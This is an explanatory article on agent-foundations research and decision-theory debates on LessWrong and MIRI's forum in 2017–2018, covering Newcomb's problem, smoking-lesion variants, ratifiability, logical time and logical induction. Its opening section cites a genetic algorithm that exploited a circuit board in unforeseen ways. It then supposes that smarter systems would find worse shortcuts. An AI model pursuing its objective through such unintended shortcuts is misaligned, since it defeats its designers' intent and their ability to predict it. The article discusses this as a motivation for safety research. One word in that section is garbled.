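# Decision theory and agent foundations on the relaunched LessWrong, 2017 to 2018

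## The forums and the questions before the relaunch

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that studies what it means, mathematically, for a system to reason, decide and pursue goals well. Most of the work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. This research consists of definitions, theorems and thought experiments, with little running software. Researchers have worked out much of it through debate on web forums. The best known is LessWrong, a community blog on human rationality that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI started in 2009 and a new team rebuilt in 2017 and 2018.

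MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* presented the programme in December 2014 under a plainer title. MIRI added the name "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish this agenda from a second one it planned to pursue in parallel.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) justify beginning work on dangerous AI with theorems by pointing to the limits of testing. They describe an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by variation and selection, had to produce an oscillator on a real circuit board. ItCONVERTED the tracks on the board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The same search on a simulated board would never have found that solution, because a simulation contains only the features its makers thought relevant. A system more intelligent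 than its designers would presumably find stranger shortcuts with worse consequences. So besides tests, Soares and Fallenstein want an exact statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but work on the problem statement could start at once.

Soares and Fallenstein use chess as their model for this. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. That tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it nobody could explain why a practical chess program should play well. MIRI wanted the equivalent for intelligence in general. Soares and Fallenstein concede that engineers often get things working before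 theory catches up, but they claim that some theory has to come first here because lives are at risk. Sympathetic outsiders doubted this, including the Open Philanthropy Project, which stated strong reservations about MIRI's research in its write-up of a grant to MIRI.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory was one of the agenda's main topics. To choose the best action, an agent can work out what would happen after each available action and compare the results. This is hard to define for a deterministic program, because the program will take exactly one action, and evaluating any other means describing a world in which the same program does something else. Rival decision theories describe that world differently. They recommend different actions in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick analysed in 1969.

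*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version of Newcomb's problem. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. You may take box B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. She has since left.

| | Box B full | Box B empty |
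|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the action with the highest expected utility when you treat your choosing it as evidence about the world. If you take one box, that is strong evidence that the box is full. The sums are:

- Box B only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

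So you take one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the first sum, which is a slip.)

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you judge an action only by its effects and ignore what it reveals. Nothing you do now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A causal reasoner who knows her own habits should put p at about 0.01, since the predictor knows them too. She then compares $10,000 with $11,000, takes both boxes, and typically gets $1,000.

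Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that nobody can be blamed for doing badly in a rigged game. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice she expects, not to how anyone reasons, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets rich. They also argue that a causal reasoner who is offered the chance, before the prediction, to bind herself to taking one box will accept, because a commitment made at that point causes the money to appear. After the prediction, she would want both boxes. Some causal theorists accept this inconsistency over time as rational, but Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason to look for another theory.

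In updateless reasoning, you choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation, from the standpoint you held before observing anything, and then follow it. In Newcomb's problem the policy shapes the prediction, so the comparison is again $990,000 against $11,000 and you take one box. EDT agrees here, but the two differ if box B is also transparent and the predictor fills it only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 when you see the million. Once you see the million, your choice is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so under EDT as well as CDT you take both. But people who would do that find the box full only one time in a hundred. The updateless chooser leaves behind $1,000 she can see, which looks absurd, but ends up with about $990,000 on average.

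Wei Dai, a regular writer on LessWrong, proposed an "updateless decision theory" in 2009. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) find two ideas in it: that choosers should choose policies, and that they should think of themselves as fixing an algorithm's output wherever it runs, including in a copy of them or a predictor's model of them. They had no satisfactory formal version of the second idea. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) later made the separation explicit, with updateless forms of both evidential and causal decision theory. Both forms take one box in Newcomb's problem, but they differ in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other and both lose if both do. There, the updateless causal reasoner still defects, while the evidential one cooperates.

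The example is less far-fetched for software than for people. Programmers who can read an agent's source code can predict its behavior to some extent, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that the problem can arise even if those predictions are imperfect.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Predicting a program also raises the problem of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements that logic already settles but the reasoner has not yet worked out. For example, the definition of π determines its 87,653rd digit, but most people have never calculated it. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first, and in standard mathematical logic any statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1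 = 2.

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them as computation proceeds. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines it through a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability, so 50 cents means 50%. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits at those prices. If the reasoner kept giving 30% to a recognisable kind of statement that turned out true 80% of the time, a simple trader could make unlimited profits by buying those shares, so a logical inductor has to raise their prices. The condition also implies that the reasoner settles on a probability of about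 10% that a remote digit of π is 7, if those digits are hard to predict, and that its beliefs become consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets the condition, but called it impractical because it wastes computation, doesn't choose what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run.

### LessWrong, the email group and MIRI's forum

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Yudkowsky had written with the economist Robin Hanson since 2006. In LessWrong's early years, posts on decision theory appeared beside essays on ethics, cognitive bias and self-improvement. Some of the people most interested in decision theory also talked in a closed email group. MIRI then built them a separate forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (IAFF), and opened it to the public on 18 March 2015 after several months of private use. The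 articles already posted there included one by Nate Soares on why conditioning on "the agent takes action *a*" is not enough, which is an objection to EDT.

Outsiders could now contribute to the IAFF, within limits. In *Welcome, new contributors!*, the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire listed the forum's subjects as decision theory, logical uncertainty, world-models that include the reasoner, self-trust, the learning of human values, and corrigibility (whether a system lets its makers correct it). He excluded general machine learning, mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, futurism, existential risk, effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing", unless someone applied them directly to the listed subjects. Moderators might close threads that strayed, and LaVictoire noted that there were other good places to discuss the excluded topics. Human rationality was LessWrong's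 whole subject, so the IAFF could hardly replace the older site.

LessWrong, the obvious other forum, was in poor shape. Yudkowsky had turned mainly to fan fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander, another of the site's leading writers, had his own blog. Old regulars agreed that the site felt like a ghost town.

In late 2016 Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, argued that people should return to LessWrong. She thought a small community might help solve the puzzle of humanity's survival, including AI safety, if its thinking accumulated. Thinking accumulates, she wrote, when people answer one another, share a vocabulary, build on earlier points and notice when someone finds an error. This requires a single conversation, with a body of posts that everyone can assume everyone else has read. LessWrong had once provided that, but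 good writing was now scattered, and a group of five could no longer count on having read any of it in common. Because a shared venue mostly benefits people other than the one posting, she asked writers to treat posting there as a civic duty.

She also thought the venue had to welcome a broad range of topics, which was nearly the opposite of the IAFF's policy. Some replies were unenthusiastic. One commenter thought it was too early for a single discussion when so little was known about how agents can be built. Another warned bloggers that Google might rank LessWrong's copy of an essay above their own.

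### The relaunch

Matthew Graves, who posts as Vaniver, took on reviving the site in 2015 but by his own account lacked some of the skills and never quite had the time. In 2017 Oliver Habryka joined him and did most of the work. *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, the greeting to testers of the closed beta, lists Habryka and Ben Pace as working on the project full-time and Graves part-time with MIRI's support. Raymond Arnold also worked on it part-time. They had an $80,000 Effective Altruism grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from Eric Rogstad, who had helped with the architecture. CFAR was the project's legal home. The old site ran on a version of Reddit's code from about 2009, and almost every volunteer who tried to improve it had failed, so the team wrote a new codebase.

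Alexander doubted that this would be enough. In a comment on Reddit he gave eight causes for the decline, and most had nothing to do with software. Yudkowsky had been able to make decision theory, metaphysics and self-help feel like parts of one philosophy; when others wrote about them, readers wondered why they were looking at a random bulletin board. He had also managed to be neither dull nor crankish, which was hard in fields that attract cranks. The audience mixed accomplished engineers with confused teenagers, and some of what they posted embarrassed the rest. A loosely worded rule against politics went largely unenforced, and one user manipulated the voting to harass opponents. Nobody was sure what deserved the prestigious "Main" section, so nearly everything went into "Discussion". Eventually good writers left because the site had a bad reputation, and the newcomers who remained made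 its reputation worse. Alexander feared that revival projects addressed this last problem and ignored most of what had caused it.

Shortly before the public opening, Habryka replied that the better question was why LessWrong should have succeeded at all. Nobody had had the mandate, time and money to look after it. He thought any intellectual community with a steady flow of newcomers produces embarrassing essays, much as physics undergraduates have naive ideas about physics until someone explains what is wrong. His remedy was to let people write them without making everyone else read them. On the new site, a post would first appear only on its author's own page, and moderators or users with high karma (the score a user gains from readers' votes) could promote it to the front page. A vote's weight would be the base-5 logarithm of the voter's karma, so someone with 625 karma would cast votes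 worth 4. Authors could also gather posts into permanent sequences, which was Habryka's answer to Salamon's wish for common reading. For Yudkowsky's absence, he offered only a list of other writers, including Alexander and Salamon, who he believed could do similar work.

The open beta began on 20 September 2017 at lesserwrong.com, while the old site stayed at its usual address. Graves had promised the community a veto, and in March 2018 the team held a vote on the move, open to everyone who had at least 1,000 karma the previous September. Of 376 eligible users, 102 voted to migrate and 15 to turn LessWrong into an archive, a vote of 87% in favour with a turnout of about 31%. One voter complained that the comment editor was still badly broken and that the ballot had no option to "migrate later". Because the only alternative was a frozen archive, the result is better evidence that people wanted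 LessWrong to continue than that they liked the new software. The new site took over lesswrong.com on 22 March 2018.

For its first six months, the new LessWrong was a beta site that might still have lost the vote. Scott Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski published their early posts of this period there. The team later redirected the beta addresses, so readers who follow links to those posts today see no sign that they first appeared on the beta. Some researchers had not waited for the result of the vote. One voter mentioned already posting most of their work on the beta rather than on the old LessWrong or the IAFF, which stayed open until the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in late 2018.

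## Demski's posts on causal and evidential reasoning, and on logical time

In the summer of 2017, before the LessWrong beta opened, Abram Demski posted *Smoking Lesion Steelman* on the IAFF to examine whether an agent ever needs causal reasoning. He saw the common view around him as being that researchers should aim for an updateless form of CDT that handles logical uncertainty. That would require an account of what would happen if a program took actions it will not take, and nobody had a good one. EDT needs only ordinary conditional probabilities. If an updateless form of EDT solved every case just as well, the harder account might be unnecessary.

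The smoking lesion problem, which has its own reference page, *Smoking Lesion*, was a popular argument for CDT on LessWrong. In the problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT you smoke if you enjoy it, while under a naive form of EDT you abstain because smokers get cancer more often. Abstaining seems foolish, since it doesn't protect anyone from cancer.

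Demski considered the smoking lesion problem ill-posed. It requires that people with the lesion smoke more than others do. But if these people follow EDT and know the problem, they don't smoke, and the correlation that deterred them disappears. An older reply on behalf of EDT, the tickle defence, is that someone with the lesion can notice her craving before she acts, and smoking then gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

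For some time Demski had thought XOR blackmail a better argument for causal decision theory. A perfect predictor who knows whether your house has termites writes to ask you for money. She sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay. Once you have the letter, paying would prove that you have no termites, so under EDT you pay, although paying has no effect on the termites. But an updateless agent compares policies before any letter comes, and refuses because a policy of paying costs money without changing the chance of termites. Since Demski wanted an updateless theory anyway, the argument gave him no reason to prefer a causal one.

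### Robots that do not know what they like

In LessWrong's slang, a steelman is the strongest version of an argument one doubts. Demski's version of the smoking lesion uses robots with two modules. One holds the robot's beliefs but has no access to its utility function. The other uses those beliefs and the utility function to score each action. The robots cannot read their own source code or watch themselves calculate, so they have no tickle to notice. Demski admitted that this is a bad design, but he thought it a plausible extrapolation of existing AI systems and a fair model of one way people are ignorant of their own values.

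A factory has made equal numbers of smoke-lovers, who value smoking at +10, and other robots, who value it at −1 because of the expense. Both kinds value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot knows all this but doesn't know which kind it is.

| | Smokes | Does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, killed | −90 | −100 |
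| Smoke-lover, not killed | +10 | 0 |
| Other robot, killed | −101 | −100 |
| Other robot, not killed | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the robots follow EDT, except that each takes a random action at some tiny rate ε. Robots that don't love smoking have no reason to smoke, so they smoke at rate ε. If smoke-lovers also smoked at rate ε, smoking would not be evidence of anything, and they would choose to smoke. If all smoke-lovers smoked, a robot that smoked could be almost sure that the hunter was coming. It would compare −90 for smoking with 0 for not smoking, and stop. The smoke-lovers therefore settle at a rate in between, k × ε.

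A reader worked out k in the comments. With equal numbers of both kinds, a robot that smokes has a k/(k + 1) chance of being a smoke-lover. Abstaining is so common that it reveals almost nothing, which leaves that chance at a half. A smoke-lover following EDT therefore calculates:

- Smoking: 10 − 100 × k/(k + 1)
- Not smoking: −100 × 0.5 = −50

These are equal when k/(k + 1) is 0.6, so k is 1.5. If the other robots smoke once in a thousand opportunities, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times in a thousand. They pass up 10 points of utility nearly every time, and the hunter destroys them anyway. More generally, if a share n of the robots are smoke-lovers, k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) as long as n is below 0.9. When n is above 0.9, smoke-lovers smoke a fraction 10 − 9/n of the time, which is about 53% when 95% of robots are smoke-lovers. The reader confirmed both formulas with a short simulation.

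Under CDT, the robot's probability of being a smoke-lover stays at one half whatever it does. A smoke-lover compares −40 for smoking with −50 for abstaining, and smokes. Updateless reasoning doesn't help EDT here, because the robots were never in a state of greater ignorance that would have led them to choose better.

One commenter looked for a similar case with a less limited agent. The agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, at even odds. It can also first do a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and will move the probability of success to 1% or 99%. Calculating first is worth 34.5 on average, and attempting the mission without calculating is worth −450. The commenter thought an EDT agent would sometimes skip the calculation and attempt the mission, because agents who attempt it have usually seen good odds. Demski answered that an EDT agent conditions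 on everything it knows, including that it has not done the calculation. The commenter then conceded that the example rested on a confusion, and kept it only to illustrate how badly designed an agent must be before CDT and EDT differ.

### Treutlein's counterexample

Johannes Treutlein replied that the same kind of robot can be used to argue against CDT. In his version, the robots don't care whether they live or die. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy and then terribly sick, so it is worth it only if the hunter kills the robot before it gets sick.

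| | Smokes | Does not smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover, killed | +10 | 0 |
| Smoke-lover, not killed | −90 | 0 |
| Other robot, killed or not | −100 | 0 |

The hunter will kill every smoke-lover, so smoke-lovers ought to smoke. Under CDT, they put the chance of being killed at a half, value smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, and abstain. Under EDT, they notice that no other robot would ever choose to smoke. They conclude that if they smoke, they are smoke-lovers and the hunter will kill them, so they value smoking at about +10.

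Treutlein thought the trouble in both stories arose because the robots were inconsistent. They are unsure which kind they are when they calculate probabilities, but use the smoke-lover's utilities when they calculate values. A robot that was unsure of its kind in both calculations would average over both utility functions. It would then learn nothing from its choice about which kind it was, and neither puzzle would arise.

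Another commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's story, with one payoff corrected, as a fairy tale. In a kingdom of good and evil people, nobody knows for certain which they are. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. The commenter argued that if half the kingdom is evil, people with no insight into their own character should leave the sword alone. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of heroism could take it, but the glow is extra information that the robots lack. The story makes CDT's caution look sensible, but EDT robots in Treutlein's problem do better even without the glow: the smoke-lovers get +10 and the others 0, while CDT robots of both kinds get 0.

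Demski called Treutlein's example excellent and immediately tried to repair CDT. He suggested first updating on an action, then asking how much better that action is than the alternative, given what it has revealed. Treutlein calculated that under this rule smoking scored +10 and abstaining at least +40, so smoke-lovers would still abstain. Demski agreed that the rule achieved less than he had thought.

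### The best action, given that you chose it

In his sequel, posted on the IAFF on 2 October 2017, Demski wrote that he had almost entirely given up on CDT after Treutlein's comment, but ended up much closer to it than he expected when he collected his arguments. CDT and EDT can differ only if the agent cannot observe some direct cause of its decision. A CDT agent cuts the links between an action and its causes before evaluating the action, which changes nothing if the agent already knows those causes.

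His new example was an absent-minded football fan who forgets which team is his favourite. He knows that when he buys a team's merchandise on impulse, he almost always picks the right team. He would love to own his team's mug and would hate to own any other. Under EDT he buys a mug, because the one he picks is very likely the right one. Under CDT he ignores what his choice reveals, and since each particular mug is more likely wrong than right, he doesn't buy one. Demski concluded that EDT mistakes evidence for influence, while CDT avoids this mistake but also ignores the evidence.

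To keep the evidence without the mistake, he proposed that an agent choose the action that is the best intervention given that it chose it. In symbols, the chosen action a* must satisfy

a* = the action a with the highest E[U | do(a), a* chosen]

where U is utility and do(a) means setting the action to a while leaving its causes alone. You suppose that you have chosen a*, learn whatever that teaches you about the world, and then check whether you would rather switch. Demski took the idea from correlated equilibria in game theory, where an outside signal tells each player what to do and nobody wants to disobey it. He named the rule causal-evidential decision theory.

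Demski's original smoke-lovers smoke under this rule, because smoking is worth 10 more whatever they suppose they have chosen. In Treutlein's version, a smoke-lover who supposes she has chosen to smoke learns that she will die, and is happy to smoke. If she supposes she has chosen to abstain, she doesn't know whether she will die, and smoking looks too risky, so she abstains. Both choices therefore confirm themselves. For the football fan, buying any of the mugs confirms itself, and so does buying nothing. In these two cases the rule permits the right answer but also permits others, and Demski warned that a bad choice could be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

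Choosing the self-confirming action with the highest expected utility brings back the fault in EDT. In the third part of the series, Demski imagined that the smoke-lovers in Treutlein's problem also hate being smoke-lovers, which takes 1,000 points off their utility. Abstaining then looks far better because it leaves them in doubt about what they are, even though they are smoke-lovers either way. Demski tried using CDT to choose among the self-confirming actions, but found that this only raised the question of which beliefs to use. He concluded that there is apparently no good general answer.

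By then he had also recognised that the rule was old. Richard Jeffrey had introduced it as "ratifiability" in *The Logic of Decision*, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recounts that adding it to CDT was a popular response to counterexamples in the early 1980s. Sometimes no action passes the test. Suppose you bet on one side of a coin against someone who is good at guessing your choice. As soon as you settle on heads, you would rather have tails. Demski's solution was for the agent to choose probabilities, here 50–50, and then pick at random, which he said guarantees that a stable choice exists. That may depend on how one defines a stable choice. In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz requires that no single option look better than the agent's current indecision, and he describes problems in which no act is ratifiable and no indecision is stable.

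### Agents that know themselves

In the third part, Demski also used ratifiability to argue for EDT. If an EDT agent knows its own policy, apart from some random exploration, its action gives it almost no new evidence about itself, so it has little evidence to mistake for causal influence. This is a strong form of the tickle defence. But the agent also loses the correlations that usually make EDT attractive. It defects against a copy of itself that uses different random numbers, and it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor can also foresee the random exploration.

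In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, Demski proved that the same choices are stable under both theories if the agent takes every action with at least some small probability, knows which probabilities it has settled on, and has nothing else directly influencing what it does. Hidden causes can then affect the action only through those probabilities. Once the probabilities are known, the action carries no evidence about the hidden causes, so CDT has no misleading correlation to disregard. Demski did not think the mathematics was very new. His more radical conclusion was that Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma are the wrong problems for theories of what would happen if you acted differently, and that researchers should tackle those problems through updateless reasoning, bargaining and other methods.

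This post exists in two copies. The LessWrong copy is dated 31 October 2017 and has a note that Demski cross-posted it from the IAFF. The IAFF copy is dated 15 November, two minutes before his post on XOR blackmail. Given that note, a version must already have been on the IAFF in October, and the November date probably comes from a revision. The third part of the Steelman series has a similar discrepancy, since it is dated 2018 but both copies of this post refer back to it. LessWrong could not yet display mathematics properly when the October copy appeared. Habryka commented that the cross-posting had convinced him to bring forward support for LaTeX, the standard system for typesetting formulas, and he announced that support on 7 November.

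Only the IAFF version has a warning at the top, where Demski added that a discussion with Benja Fallenstein had made him much less optimistic because XOR blackmail did not fit his assumptions. When the predictor can foresee even the agent's random exploration, the letter makes that exploration correlate with the termites, and the agent can no longer remove the misleading correlation by knowing its own policy. Yet paying plainly seems to have no effect on termites. The LessWrong version has an extra argument about agents that do not randomise, but readers there had to go on to the next post in the sequence, *XOR Blackmail & Causality* (2017), to learn of the problem.

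Demski returned to the argument in October 2018, when he called the assumption that nothing else influences the action the hardest to accept. In *Dutch-Booking CDT* he then argued that if an agent's causal expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can sell it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The less probable the action, the smaller the loss, so the argument is weak for actions the agent rarely takes. He replaced this version with a revised one in 2020.

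Caspar Oesterheld, who had corresponded with him about it, made a related argument in academic philosophy. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a choice in which a follower of CDT willingly accepts an expected loss, then extends it to a series of choices that makes the loss certain. Later posts that link to *Smoking Lesion Steelman* include *Can you control the past?* (2021), which rejects CDT and presents EDT as more attractive but still troublesome, and *How to not do decision theory backwards* (March 2026).

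### Logical time

If agents that know themselves defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma under both theories, cooperation needs another basis, and one candidate emerged on LessWrong in 2018. In a short post on 10 July, Scott Garrabrant argued that Bayesian probability suits only things that are "space-like separated" from you. In physics, two events are space-like separated if neither can influence the other. Garrabrant applied the term to facts in general, including mathematical ones. In his usage, facts that affect your calculation are in your past, and facts that depend on its result are in your future. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability assume that a fact does not depend on what you believe about it. That assumption fails for a statement such as "you give this statement a probability below one half".

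Demski developed the idea in a post of 20 September 2018 under the name "logical time", which he and several others had come up with on a conference call. Suppose you are playing chess and think of moving your bishop. You play out the game in your head, see that you lose in a few moves, and leave the bishop where it is. Your actual move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game comes earlier in logical time. Predicting someone means trying to be later than they are, which isn't always an advantage. In chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, you would rather be earlier, so that the other driver has to take your choice as given.

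Demski argued that in logical time, all games are repeated games. An agent facing a decision can look at similar decisions that are simple enough to work out, including the same game between the same players with less time to think, and these serve as earlier rounds. So even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, two agents can use tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. Each looks at what the other did in the simpler versions and does the same. Betrayal no longer looks free of consequences, because a slightly later version of the other player will have taken it into account.

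Demski himself raised the main difficulty. Under the folk theorem, almost any outcome can be stable in a repeated game. Tit-for-tat is stable, but so is nearly constant betrayal, and nothing in logical time favours the better outcome. An agent in a repeated game also has to learn what the other player does while teaching that player to behave well, and it is hard to say what doing both at once would mean. Players of ordinary repeated games can at least practise over many matches. In logical time, the repetition already includes every version of the game, so there is no higher level at which to practise.

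The closest formal result is *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)*, which appeared by June 2018. It concerns logical inductors of similar strength that play each other repeatedly. They tend towards correlated equilibria of the single game, provided that none of them ends up treating its own move as evidence about the others' moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect. Demski acknowledged that these agents consider only the current decision and do worse as a result, even in that decision. Tit-for-tat in logical time was therefore an intuition without a supporting theorem, and he asked readers not to take the concept too seriously or try to define it formally.

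One reader objected to the term "logical time" and preferred "functional time", but Demski liked the paradox that logical truths are timeless, yet any system of proof has to reach them in some order. Another reader asked why agents could not learn to play a single game well by repeating it without remembering earlier rounds. Demski replied that agents need memory to learn, but that with memory they will start to teach the other player. In chicken, an agent might learn to drive straight because that trains the other driver to swerve.

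One of the people who had helped coin the term raised a more serious problem. Two agents may have no reason to imagine the same series of simpler games. If their past rounds differ, neither can tell whether the other is copying its last move. Tit-for-tat between strangers would need some agreement about which games count as earlier, and Demski's post did not supply one.

His post also left open whether two agents can each be later than the other. Traditional game theory seems to need such loops, since in equilibrium each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. By January 2024, *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* had answered the question for programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot, a program from earlier work on cooperation, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, each finds the proof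 and cooperates. The loop is harmless here and leads to mutual cooperation, which is not an equilibrium of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

But a small change in the program reverses the result. RaifBot defects only if it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two RaifBots defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous. Each pair reaches a consistent outcome, but the outcomes differ because the programs try to prove different ones. The post's remedy is to give the program's proof search a list of acceptable outcomes in order of preference. The designers can then choose among the self-fulfilling prophecies in advance, which Demski's rule for single agents did not allow.

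## Two technical ideas rewritten for a wider readership, and the prize that rewarded such writing

Demski's posts on CDT and EDT moved between the IAFF and LessWrong with few changes. But for LessWrong's readers, he also turned a theorem about mathematical belief into a hand-drawn comic, and Garrabrant expanded a terse note on misleading measures into a post that won a cash prize.

### How to mislead someone with true theorems

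*All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a mathematician who assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and updates by Bayes' rule whenever someone shows her a proof. Demski proved that a "troll" who shows her only true theorems, in an order he chooses, can push her confidence in a statement as low or as high as he likes, and back again. The forum dates the post January 2018, but the result is older, since Demski wrote a sequel in May 2016.

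The troll relies on consequences that the mathematician has not noticed. For example, the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. People who learn this sometimes come to doubt the axiom.

The simplest version of the proof is mostly Garrabrant's. Suppose the mathematician gives a statement A a probability of 80%. The troll finds a theorem T that she does not yet recognise as one and thinks unlikely even if A is true. Say her 80% consists of 30% for "A and T" and 50% for "A but not T". The troll proves to her that A implies T, which is true because any statement implies a theorem. She has to rule out "A but not T", which leaves 30% for A against 20% for not-A, so her probability for A drops to 60%.

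If she gives T a probability of one half or less, assuming A, this step at least halves the odds on A. Ten such steps take a belief from 50% to below 0.1%. To push the belief up, the troll does the same to not-A. One reader wondered why the one-half limit mattered, since A also loses probability when T's probability is higher. Another replied that the limit matters only for speed, because it guarantees that the troll makes steady progress.

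The troll can always find a suitable theorem if a program can calculate the mathematician's probabilities. No program that always halts can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every disprovable one. If she gave every theorem a probability above one half and every disprovable statement a probability of one half or less, a program could do this by calculating her probabilities. So she must give some theorem too low a probability or some disprovable statement too high a probability. In the second case, the troll uses the statement's negation, which is a theorem.

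If A can be neither proved nor disproved, the troll can keep this up forever. Otherwise a proof eventually settles the matter, but until then the troll can make her belief as wrong as it likes. Demski worried less about malicious trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by looking at proofs in an unlucky order.

Someone at MIRI suggested that the mathematician should consider who is choosing the proofs, as you would if someone were choosing which balls from a ball pit to show you. Demski had no good way to model this. His sequel, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, sketched an argument that trolling is fairly easy, and noted that a troll who cannot find theorems powerful enough to halve the odds can use weaker ones.

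Logical inductors are immune to trolling, but they do not update by Bayes' rule. Demski wanted a reasoner that does, because he suspected that an agent that changed its mathematical beliefs in any other way would want to rewrite itself.

### Eisenstat's solution

The researcher Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian method that resists trolls. Demski published it on the IAFF on 23 January 2018 as *An Untrollable Mathematician*. It works as follows:

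1. Choose a probability distribution μ over individual statements that gives every statement some chance.
2. Draw statements from μ one after another, for ever, and reject any that contradict the earlier ones.
3. Treat the resulting sequence as the order in which nature announces facts. Your belief in a statement is the probability that it appears somewhere in the sequence.
4. When someone proves a theorem, update on the fact that this theorem came next.

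Demski had already proposed drawing statements in this way. Eisenstat's new idea was to interpret the sequence as the order in which the statements are announced, and Demski asked in the post why he hadn't thought of it himself.

The method checks only for contradictions that follow from the logic of "and", "or" and "not". For example, it detects that "A and B" contradicts "not A". If showing that B rules out A requires a clever proof, the method allows both until someone announces that fact. This restriction makes it possible to calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time.

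If the announcements so far have left a statement φ open, the next draw is φ with probability at least μ(φ), so belief in φ cannot fall below μ(φ). The next draw is "not φ" with probability at least μ(not φ), which would rule φ out, so belief in φ cannot rise above 1 − μ(not φ). If μ(φ) is 0.02 and μ(not φ) is 0.01, belief in φ stays between 2% and 99%, whatever the troll proves. Rejecting contradictions only raises the minimum. If the announcements have ruled out statements with a total weight of 0.2, the chance that φ comes next is 0.02 / 0.8, or 2.5%. The troll can still announce that A implies T, but this only restricts later draws, and A is at least as likely to come next as it was before.

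Beliefs also converge, even about statements that nobody ever proves or disproves. A reader of the IAFF post gave a simple argument for one step of the proof. It starts with a finite set of statements large enough that all those outside it have a total weight below 0.0002. If μ(φ) is 0.02, a draw is over 100 times as likely to be φ as to be anything outside the set. So there is a better than 99% chance that φ is settled before any draw falls outside the set.

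A finite set has only finitely many combinations of true and false, so at some point the troll has ruled out every combination he ever will. After that, new theorems can connect φ only to statements outside the set, and such theorems hardly change the belief in φ. A large enough set makes the remaining movement as small as you like. The final beliefs depend on which statements are eventually announced but not on their order, and if the announced statements include every logical truth, the final beliefs are fully consistent.

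One LessWrong reader pointed out that the weights in μ must add up to 1, so at most 100 statements can have a weight of 1% or more. For nearly all statements, the limits on belief are so loose that a troll can still cause huge swings before the belief settles.

The method is also much worse at learning than logical induction. It always predicts that future announcements will come from the same μ, apart from those it has ruled out. If a troll has selected a thousand theorems of one kind, the method still does not predict that he will select another. A logical inductor would learn from a million digits of π how often to expect a 7, but this method would not. One commenter called the way the method avoids trolling "a bit cheaty". Demski still considered logical induction the gold standard, but he hoped simple sampling methods like Eisenstat's could be given more of its good properties.

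### The hand-drawn version

The IAFF post is short and dense, and Demski took much of it from Eisenstat's notes. It received 23 points and almost no discussion apart from the reader's alternative proof.

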